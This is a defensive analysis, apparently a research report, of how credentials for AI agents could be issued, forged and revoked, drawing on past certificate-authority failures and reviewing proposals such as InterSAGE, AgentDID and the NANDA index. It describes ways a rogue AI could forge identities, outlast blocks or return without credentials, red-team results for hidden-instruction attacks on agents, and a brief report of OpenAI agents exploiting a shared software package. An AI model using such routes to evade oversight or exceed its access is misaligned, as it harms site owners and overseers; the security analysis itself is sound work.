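In 2015 the Chinese certificate authority CNNIC gave an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings, an intermediate certificate that could vouch for almost any website. MCS put it into a firewall that impersonated sites to inspect traffic. Mozilla blocked that certificate, then stopped accepting new certificates from CNNIC's roots.

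The speed of a block therefore seems to depend mainly on whether an outsider can make false certificates. The authority's size seems to matter more for how many honest certificate holders browser makers are willing to harm. Singh's *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised* reports that they removed eMudhra's G3 root within ten days, although Google had warned that legitimate sites could stop working. It is hard to imagine them doing that to an authority with 30 percent of the web's certificates. But neither Symantec nor Entrust is known to have lost a signing key, so nobody has had to make that choice.

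Size didn't save Symantec's own certificate business, which it sold to DigiCert before Chrome had finished the withdrawal. The extra time benefited its customers.

A large issuer of agent credentials would probably be phased out gradually too, and after a key theft the delay would also help the impostors. Browser makers can phase out an authority fairly safely because receipts from the public logs show when it issued each certificate. The Web Bot Auth draft has no equivalent, so a thief could backdate forged credentials to before any cut-off. Browser makers are also few and used to acting together. No comparable group exists for agent credentials, so each network and site would probably set its own cut-off date.

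### From a website certificate to an agent's identity

Another organization's failure could harm an agent issuer that had made no mistakes itself. An attacker with a false certificate for the issuer's website and a way to divert traffic could give verifiers a false key directory, provided the verifiers trusted the authority that issued the certificate. Cloudflare notes this last condition in its account of Fina's mistake.

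The interception may not need to last long. A verifier stores the directory and normally keeps it for as long as the server's reply allows. In this attack, the attacker sends the reply, so he could set that time to a month instead of a day. Unless the verifier set its own limit, a few seconds of diverted traffic could let him impersonate the travel company's agent for a month. The draft tells verifiers to follow the server's storage instructions and sets no maximum.

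A false directory could also shut out the real agent. Under the draft's rules, a newer directory replaces an older one, and operators retire keys by leaving them out of the new version. An attacker who listed only his own key would therefore remove the travel company's.

The attacker might prefer to list both keys, so that the real assistant kept working and nobody noticed. Cloudflare makes this harder by requiring every listed key to sign the whole directory, and the attacker can't sign with the travel company's key. He would have to leave that key out, and the real assistant's requests would start to fail. A failure might also prompt the verifier to fetch the directory again. If the attacker was no longer diverting traffic, the verifier would get the genuine file and the attack would end.

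The number of sites affected depends on who fetches the directories. If a network such as Cloudflare fetches them for its customers, one false directory could mislead all of those customers. Diverting a large network's traffic is harder than diverting a small shop's, but an attacker would gain much more from it.

### What registered keys change

One answer would be to register keys in advance, so that verifiers don't need to look them up. But in Cloudflare's programme, operators register only the address of their directory, as the technical reference sysdesign-wiki notes, so the keys still depend on website certificates.

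If the operator put the key itself in the register, a false website certificate would not fool a verifier that relied only on the register, so the eMudhra failure could not have affected the agent's identity. But changing a key would be harder. Under Web Bot Auth, an operator can replace a key by editing its own directory. With a registered key, it would have to convince whoever runs the register that the request was genuine, and a rogue AI could try to send such a request too. Verifiers would also keep accepting a stolen key until it was removed from the register and they received the updated version.

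Web Bot Auth allows a looser arrangement, in which someone collects operators' keys and distributes the list to verifiers. A verifier may attribute a listed key to an operator's address only if the list includes a directory signature made with that key. But anyone can generate a key and use it to sign a file naming someone else's domain. Only the HTTPS connection shows who controls the domain, and a verifier that relies on the list never makes that connection. Someone who could edit the list could therefore add their own key under any operator's name.

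A register of keys would effectively be an issuer, because someone who could change its entries could add keys, as if requesting credentials, or delete them, as if revoking credentials. After DigiNotar was compromised, browser makers could drop it and keep every other authority. But a site that relied on its network both to keep the register and to check signatures would have to change networks or turn the check off.

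## Which designs would limit the damage?

Designers of identity systems for agents disagree about whether a single organization should vouch for every agent. That organization could cut off a rogue agent everywhere with one decision. But an attacker would need to break into only that organization, and whoever ran it would decide which agents could use the web.

### The case for a central issuer

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Global Agent Registry that signs a credential for every agent, much as a CA signs one for a website. Two organisations that had never dealt with each other could then check each other's agents, because both would trust the registry. Without it, every pair of organisations has to make its own agreement, so n organisations need n(n − 1)/2 agreements. For 1,000 organisations that is 499,500 agreements, whereas with a registry each organisation enrols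 once.

A registry also makes expulsion more effective. In InterSAGE, revoking an agent's credential also revokes those of every agent working under its authority, so a rogue AI couldn't carry on through helpers it had appointed. It couldn't apply to another issuer either, whereas with 50 separate issuers, an operator that lost its credential at one could try the other 49, which might not know its record.

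A central issuer could probably also afford better security than a small one. DigiNotar's website-certificate business, for example, was too small to pay for much security.

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that China's internet regulator has called for something similar (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The regulator wants a centralised registration platform where others could look up each agent's developer, deployment method, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

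### The case against

Anyone who stole the registry's root key could sign a credential for any agent. Zou and colleagues assume that the registry is honest and its key is safe, and leave protecting the key to outside measures such as hardware security modules. These assumptions are normal for a protocol paper, but they exclude the failure that matters most here.

Their design does defend against smaller thefts. An agent's credential ties it to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in, and the registry checks each one separately, so someone who steals an operator's login can't swap in different code. But the registry makes these checks before it signs, and its signature is the only one in the formula for the credential. A thief with the registry's key could presumably skip the checks and fill in all four entries, unless verifiers also checked the developer's own signature.

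A registry that decides which agents to admit could turn away a competitor's agents or a critic's, and a government could order it to. Website owners whose DigiNotar certificates were no longer trusted could buy others, but an operator rejected by the only registry would have no alternative. Removing that registry if it behaved badly would be even harder than removing Symantec, because every agent would depend on it.

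Separate organizations can hold the powers to issue credentials and to block them. On the web, many CAs issue certificates and a few browser makers can block any of them. A similar arrangement for agents would keep much of the benefit of a central registry, since one decision could still cut off a rogue agent or a failed issuer. An intruder who compromised the blocking organization could shut out honest agents but couldn't impersonate them.

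### What the probabilities look like

Suppose there are 50 issuers, and each has a 1 percent chance in any year of a failure that lets an outsider make false credentials. The figures are for illustration, since nobody knows the real rate. If verifiers accept a credential for any agent from any issuer, as browsers do with websites and CAs, one failure is enough to expose everyone. The chance of at least one in a year is

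1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39 percent.

A single central issuer with the same 1 percent risk would be far safer. To match it, each of the 50 issuers would need a risk of about 0.02 percent a year, or one failure in 5,000 years.

If each issuer may vouch only for its own agents, the chance of a failure somewhere is still 39 percent, but each failure exposes only 2 percent of the agents. Any particular agent faces a 1 percent risk, the same as under a central issuer. A central issuer fails about once a century and exposes every agent, while the separate issuers have a smaller failure about every two years. The smaller failures seem preferable because a small issuer can replace its credentials quickly, and verifiers can block it at once without rejecting most agents.

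Verifiers could also demand credentials from two issuers. If the issuers fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. That figure applies only if the verifier knows in advance which two issuers serve the agent. If it accepts credentials from any two of the 50 issuers, an attacker can use whichever two fail, and the chance that at least two fail in a year is about 9 percent.

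The 1 in 10,000 estimate also includes pairs of failures that happen in the same year but don't overlap. If each failure lasted 30 days, two in the same year would overlap only about 16 percent of the time, and the risk would fall to about 1 in 60,000. But a stolen key can work for much longer than 30 days if nobody notices the theft.

Failures are unlikely to be fully independent. Let p be each issuer's yearly risk and β the share of failures that come from a cause common to both. Then

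P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 1 percent and β at 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900, almost all of it from shared causes.

Requiring two issuers reduces availability, because the agent needs both to be working. An issuer that is down 0.1 percent of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year, so an agent that depends on two could lose up to 17.5 hours. Naming three issuers for each agent and accepting any two of them would let the agent keep working when one is down.

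| Rule for admitting an agent | Yearly chance of a forgery, independent failures | Yearly chance, a tenth of failures shared | Time a year without enough issuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 50 issuers | 39% | 36% | Practically none |
| One named issuer | 1% | 1% | 8.8 hours |
| Two named issuers, both required | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 | 17.5 hours |
| Any two of three named issuers | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 | 95 seconds |

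The last column assumes independent outages. If a tenth of them hit all three issuers at once, the 95 seconds become about 54 minutes, which is still much better than with one issuer. The two-of-three rule gives up a little security for a large gain in availability, but operators would have to enrol with all three issuers, and every verifier would have to know which issuers each agent had named.

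### Where the proposals put the root of trust

Several published designs avoid a central registry, and each moves the root of trust somewhere else.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets each agent's controller create its identifier and record it, with its public keys, on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Issuers then sign credentials describing the agent's model, tools and test results. The controller holds an administrative key that can change the record, and the agent uses a separate key for everyday signing. If a thief copies the everyday key, the controller can replace it on the ledger without asking an issuer.

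Xu and colleagues call this "trustless" in their subtitle, but they assume that issuers behave correctly and that each verifier keeps a list of trusted issuers. Their security proof covers an attacker who controls any number of agents and the network, but not one who controls an issuer. Someone with a trusted issuer's key couldn't take over an existing agent's identifier, because that requires the keys on the ledger, but they could create a new agent and give it a perfect record. That would be enough for a rogue AI that only needed access, though no honest operator would take the blame for its conduct.

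Xu and colleagues tested the design on an Ethereum test network. Registering an identifier took about 15 seconds and was estimated to cost less than a dollar. A full check of one agent by another took about 13.5 seconds, even when 50 pairs of agents ran it at once. Verifying identity took nearly half that time, mostly waiting for the blockchain, and much of the rest went to a small task that showed the agent was working. The design is meant for millions of agents, far more than the test included. A website also couldn't spend 13.5 seconds checking every request, so it would presumably check once and issue a session token, which a thief could copy.

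Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, built a similar system with two groups of agents. Here too, verifiers trust issuers to act honestly. In the test, both groups used a shared ledger run by the government of British Columbia, Canada. They left each agent's language model in charge of the security steps, partly because a model can interpret claims written in ordinary prose. They report that the system works but has limitations when the model alone controls those steps. Those limitations are a good reason to put the checks in ordinary code, where a persuasive message can't change them.

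*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) describes the NANDA index as a quilt of registries. For each agent, the index holds a record of at most 120 bytes that points to a longer signed description stored elsewhere. A company can list its agents directly, or have the index point to its own store and control access there. Issuers work within trust zones, each covering a particular domain, and the zones can cross-sign each other. A failed issuer should then harm only its own zone and any zones that accept its signatures. Cross-signing is a risk, because it left a second valid path to bad certificates after both the DigiNotar and eMudhra incidents.

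Nguyen and Husain's Agent Trust Infrastructure has no shared root. Each organisation's CA may vouch only for that organisation, and partners exchange CA public keys directly. An intruder who controlled one CA could forge agent identities for that organisation but not for any other.

Nguyen and Husain tested this check with an attack in which one member's CA vouched for an organisation it didn't own. Without the check, the attack failed 75 percent of the time, but only because the agents' models refused the request. With the check, it always failed. In another test, refusing all contact with a compromised partner raised the share of attacks stopped from 37 to 93 percent. Across all 14 attacks, the full set of defences raised that share from 43 to 84 percent, though Nguyen and Husain filled in some of those values by reasoning instead of measuring them. Across the 11 attacks they measured in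 full, it rose from 40 to 80 percent.

The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, but the eight organisations were simulated in one program, so that figure leaves out network delays. The attacks involved only two of the organisations. Nguyen and Husain didn't test an attacker using a stolen CA key to invent agents for that CA's own organisation, which their rule isn't designed to stop.

Exchanging keys directly suits a group of universities or suppliers that already know each other. Eight organisations need only 28 exchanges to cover every pair. The method is impractical on the open web, because a shop can't exchange keys in advance with every operator whose agent might visit.

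| Proposal | Root of trust | What an intruder there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, InterSAGE | The global registry's key | Vouch for or revoke any agent |
| Raskar and colleagues, NANDA index | Issuers within each trust zone | Make false claims in that zone and in zones that accept its signatures |
| Xu and colleagues, AgentDID | The ledger and each issuer on the verifier's list | With an issuer's key, give new agents false records |
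| Nguyen and Husain, Agent Trust Infrastructure | Each organisation's own CA | Invent agents for that organisation |

Zou and colleagues say their registry could also be a federation of several bodies or run on a ledger. The 39 percent calculation would apply to the federation if every member could vouch for every agent. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave performance tests to later publications.

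### Limiting what an issuer may vouch for

Restricting each issuer to its own set of agents does more than any other single remedy to limit the damage from a stolen issuer key. In the 50-issuer example, it reduces the number of agents exposed by a factor of 50. The restriction works only if verifiers enforce it, which Microsoft's software failed to do when Storm-0558 used a consumer key.

It also does little when one issuer's territory is very large. A cloud company that vouches for millions of customers' agents could give each customer a separate signing key, so a thief with one key could impersonate only that customer's agents. But an intruder who controlled the system that hands out those keys could still impersonate any customer's agents.

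A credential can also limit what its holder may do. InterSAGE sets a ceiling on each agent's permissions, and an agent that delegates work can pass on only permissions it already has. A session between two agents allows only what both ceilings and the site's own rules permit. A thief who stole the credential of an agent permitted only to read timetables couldn't use it to buy tickets, even if the railway's rules were too loose. But the registry signs the ceilings, so a thief with the registry's key could set them as high as they liked.

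### Public logs of agent credentials

Public logs let website owners find certificates they never requested, and a similar log could let agent operators find credentials they never requested. A verifier would refuse any credential without a receipt from a log, so a thief with an issuer's key would have to publish each forgery to use it. The receipts would also provide the reliable dates needed for a gradual phase-out.

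The number of log entries could be a problem. If an issuer with 4 million agents replaced every credential every five minutes, the log would receive about 1.15 billion entries a day. It might be better to log each agent's long-term public key once and have verifiers accept short-lived credentials only for a logged key. A thief would then have to log a false key before using it.

The travel company could set an alert for any new key under its own name, but nobody would be watching for keys under the name of an operator that a rogue AI had just invented. Logs also reveal business relationships. Nguyen and Husain raise this concern about certificates and audit records, and a public log would make both easier to study.

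An organisation's private log offers weak protection unless outsiders hold copies. Nguyen and Husain's system keeps a signed log of agents' actions in which each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so changing an old entry makes the next code no longer match. In their tests, the system caught edits but not the removal of the latest entries. Someone with the organisation's signing key could also forge the entire log.

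### Splitting the signing key

An issuer can divide its signing key among several holders so that none of them can sign alone. Suppose the key is 7 (a real one has more than 70 digits). Software picks a random number, say 5, and gives three holders one number each: 7 + 5 × 1 = 12, 7 + 5 × 2 = 17 and 7 + 5 × 3 = 22.

Any two holders can recover the key. The first holder has 12 and the third has 22, a difference of 10 over two steps, so each step is 5 and the key is 12 − 5 = 7. One holder alone can't recover it, because 12 is consistent with any key. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number, so that a single share gives no information about the key.

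With suitable signature schemes, the holders can sign without putting the key back together. Each makes a partial signature, and software combines two of them into one that any verifier can check against the ordinary public key, so websites would need no new software.

The holders can also replace their shares without changing the key, by adding shares of zero. Adding 3, 6 and 9 produces 15, 23 and 31, which still give the key, 7. If a thief stole the old 12 last month and steals the new 23 today, the same calculation gives him 1 instead of 7. To get the key, he has to steal two shares between one replacement and the next.

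Splitting a key among several holders protects against theft from a single place, such as a computer's memory or a dishonest employee's desk. It doesn't protect against an intruder who gets the holders to sign false requests, as DigiNotar's intruder did with the company's hardware modules. To prevent that, each holder would have to check the evidence about the applicant before signing, instead of relying on a shared approval system. The step that creates the shares also needs testing, since eMudhra's failure came from a faulty script in its key ceremony.

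### Short lifetimes and credentials tied to a machine

Raskar and colleagues propose credentials that last less than five minutes, which they say allows revocation in under a second. A thief could still use a stolen credential for up to five minutes unless the verifier also checked a revocation list on each request. Raskar and colleagues also count offline verification as an advantage, but a verifier that checks credentials offline won't learn that one has been revoked.

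Five-minute credentials would still be a great improvement, since many stolen secrets keep working for weeks or months. But to supply 4 million agents, the issuer would have to sign more than 13,000 credentials a second continuously, and any outage longer than five minutes would stop every agent. If credentials lasted a day and agents renewed them after 12 hours, agents could keep working through a 12-hour issuer outage, but a thief could use a stolen credential for up to a day.

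Verifiers also need to be able to trust a certificate's expiry date. Nguyen and Husain's test system stored the date outside the signed data, so anyone able to alter a certificate could extend its validity. They acknowledge this and say that a full version would sign the date.

In their guidance on agents' identities, Bengio and colleagues recommend giving agents unique, verifiable identifiers and credentials that are "positively scoped, time-limited, and non-transferable by the agent". They also recommend that developers let agents show who authorised them and for what, and that cloud platforms tie credentials to the environment where the agent runs. Google Cloud already ties credentials this way for agents on one of its services, to stop a thief from using a stolen credential elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues ask organisations to decide what happens to a credential when an agent keeps running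 after its user's session ends.

These measures would have stopped many attacks that used copied credentials, including some like the Okta break-in. They don't help when an intruder has the issuer's key, because he can sign a credential that names his own machine. Bengio and colleagues assign duties to model developers, agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms. Their guidance on identity doesn't cover what to do when an issuer fails, so an operator that followed it would still need a plan for that.

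### Blocking that reaches every program

Chrome's team published a block for eMudhra's keys 100 minutes after the report, but much other software stayed exposed for days. Agent credentials will mostly pass between programs that aren't browsers, so those programs need to be able to block compromised keys from the start.

A list of blocked issuers would be short, so every verifier could hold a complete copy and fetch a new one every few minutes. Verifiers would have to fetch the list while running, because a copy built into a container would go out of date. The body that signs the list could also block any issuer, by mistake or on purpose. Requiring two of three independent bodies to sign each change would slow an emergency block slightly and make a false one much harder.

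The published designs leave much of the work of revocation and recovery undone. In Agent Trust Infrastructure, each organisation keeps its own list of revoked agents. Nguyen and Husain haven't built a way to share revocations between organisations or measured how long recovery would take. InterSAGE's registry would hold all revocations in one place, but verifiers would still have to look them up. Concentration helps here, because a network such as Cloudflare could block an agent on all its customers' sites at once.

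Blocking also has limited effect while sites admit agents without credentials. Bengio and colleagues report that compliance with identification norms is uneven and that some popular agents ignore instructions such as robots.txt. As long as many honest agents operate without credentials, a rogue AI that loses its credential can return without one.

### Checking behaviour after admission

Every measure described so far is meant to keep false credentials out. Limits on what an admitted agent can do still work when its credential is false, because they don't depend on the issuer.

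Nguyen and Husain tested three such rules. Their system refused any request by one organisation to change another's records, refused to process the same transaction twice, and refused bulk exports from a sensitive office. With the first rule, the system stopped 71 percent of attacks that tried to change another organisation's records, up from 16 percent. With the second, it stopped 75 percent of repeated-transaction attacks, up from 15 percent. The export rule made no measurable difference, because most of the models already refused those requests. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before, 92 percent of the time compared with 91 percent.

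The rules missed some attacks because each rule detects only a particular kind of action. For instance, the system identifies a repeated transaction by its number, which some models left out. The defences don't address hidden instructions, and the share of those attacks stopped stayed at about half. When two offices' agents combined private data about one person, the system could flag the request for review but not block it, because a legitimate request would have looked the same.

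AgentDID has a different kind of check, in which one agent gives another a small task to confirm that it is online and can use its tools. This catches an agent that has stopped working or exaggerates its abilities, but a capable rogue AI would pass.

A limit on each agent is also not enough if an intruder can create agents. Suppose a shop lets each new agent spend 50 dollars before a person has to approve more. Someone with an issuer's signing key could create 10,000 agents and spend 500,000 dollars. The shop would need to limit the total that one issuer's new agents can spend in a day. If it normally sees 200 new agents a day from that issuer, a daily limit of 10,000 dollars would cover ordinary business and cap the loss. The limit would delay some honest customers on busy days, and it would not catch an intruder who stayed under it.

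### Are the issuers really independent?

The benefit of a second issuer depends almost entirely on how much it shares with the first. This table uses the earlier formula and assumes each issuer's risk is 1 percent a year.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both fail in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

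Nobody seems to have measured this share for issuers. If it is a tenth, adding a third issuer and requiring all three lowers the odds only from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,000. Keeping two issuers but cutting the share to a twentieth lowers them to 1 in 1,700. Removing shared weaknesses therefore reduces the risk more than adding issuers.

Two issuers with different names and owners may still depend on the same systems. Their staff might log in through the same identity provider, and then a flaw like the one Mollema found in Microsoft's Entra ID would expose both. They might rent servers from the same cloud company or install the same software package. OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a shared package when they replaced one in an internal store. The issuers might also protect their keys with the same model of processor. An audit won't necessarily reveal any of these dependencies.

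Shared AI models are a newer risk. If two issuers used the same model to check applicants' documents, one hidden instruction might fool both. Issuers using different models would be less likely to fall for the same trick. Nguyen and Husain's results give some evidence for this. On two of their five models, none of the hidden-instruction attacks were stopped, while another model resisted 93 percent of them. The models were small or fairly old, and the agents were answering questions about students, so the figures may not carry over to issuers.

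A panel of five models judged whether each attack in that experiment had succeeded, and four of them were also among the models tested. The judges agreed on 96 percent of their votes. Nguyen and Husain take this as a sign that no single judge mattered much, but models with the same blind spot would also agree.

Bengio and colleagues treat failures that spread between agents as a separate risk and recommend testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. They also say no party can do this alone, and the same would apply to issuers.

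The formula also leaves out the attacker's choices. It treats a failure as an accident, but an intruder who needs two issuers and already has one has a strong reason to attack the other. The risk of losing both then depends on the chance of getting into the second issuer after the first. If that chance is 10 percent, the risk is 1 in 1,000, however little the two issuers share. A rogue AI that could use copies of itself to attack both at once might have better odds.

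Verifiers can't tell from a credential whether two issuers rely on the same suppliers. Issuers would have to disclose which software, cloud hosts, identity providers and AI models they use, but a public list would also show attackers which supplier to target. An auditor could instead see the full lists in confidence and publish only which pairs of issuers overlap too much to count as independent.
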